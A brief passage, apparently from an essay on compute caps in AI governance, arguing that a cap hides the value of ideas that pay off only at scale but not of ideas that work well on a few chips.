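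A cap could still keep the discoverers from learning how good their idea was if, like the transformer, it showed its full advantage only in large runs. The cap would not offer this protection against an idea that worked well on a few chips from the start, which would also be the easiest to develop in secret.
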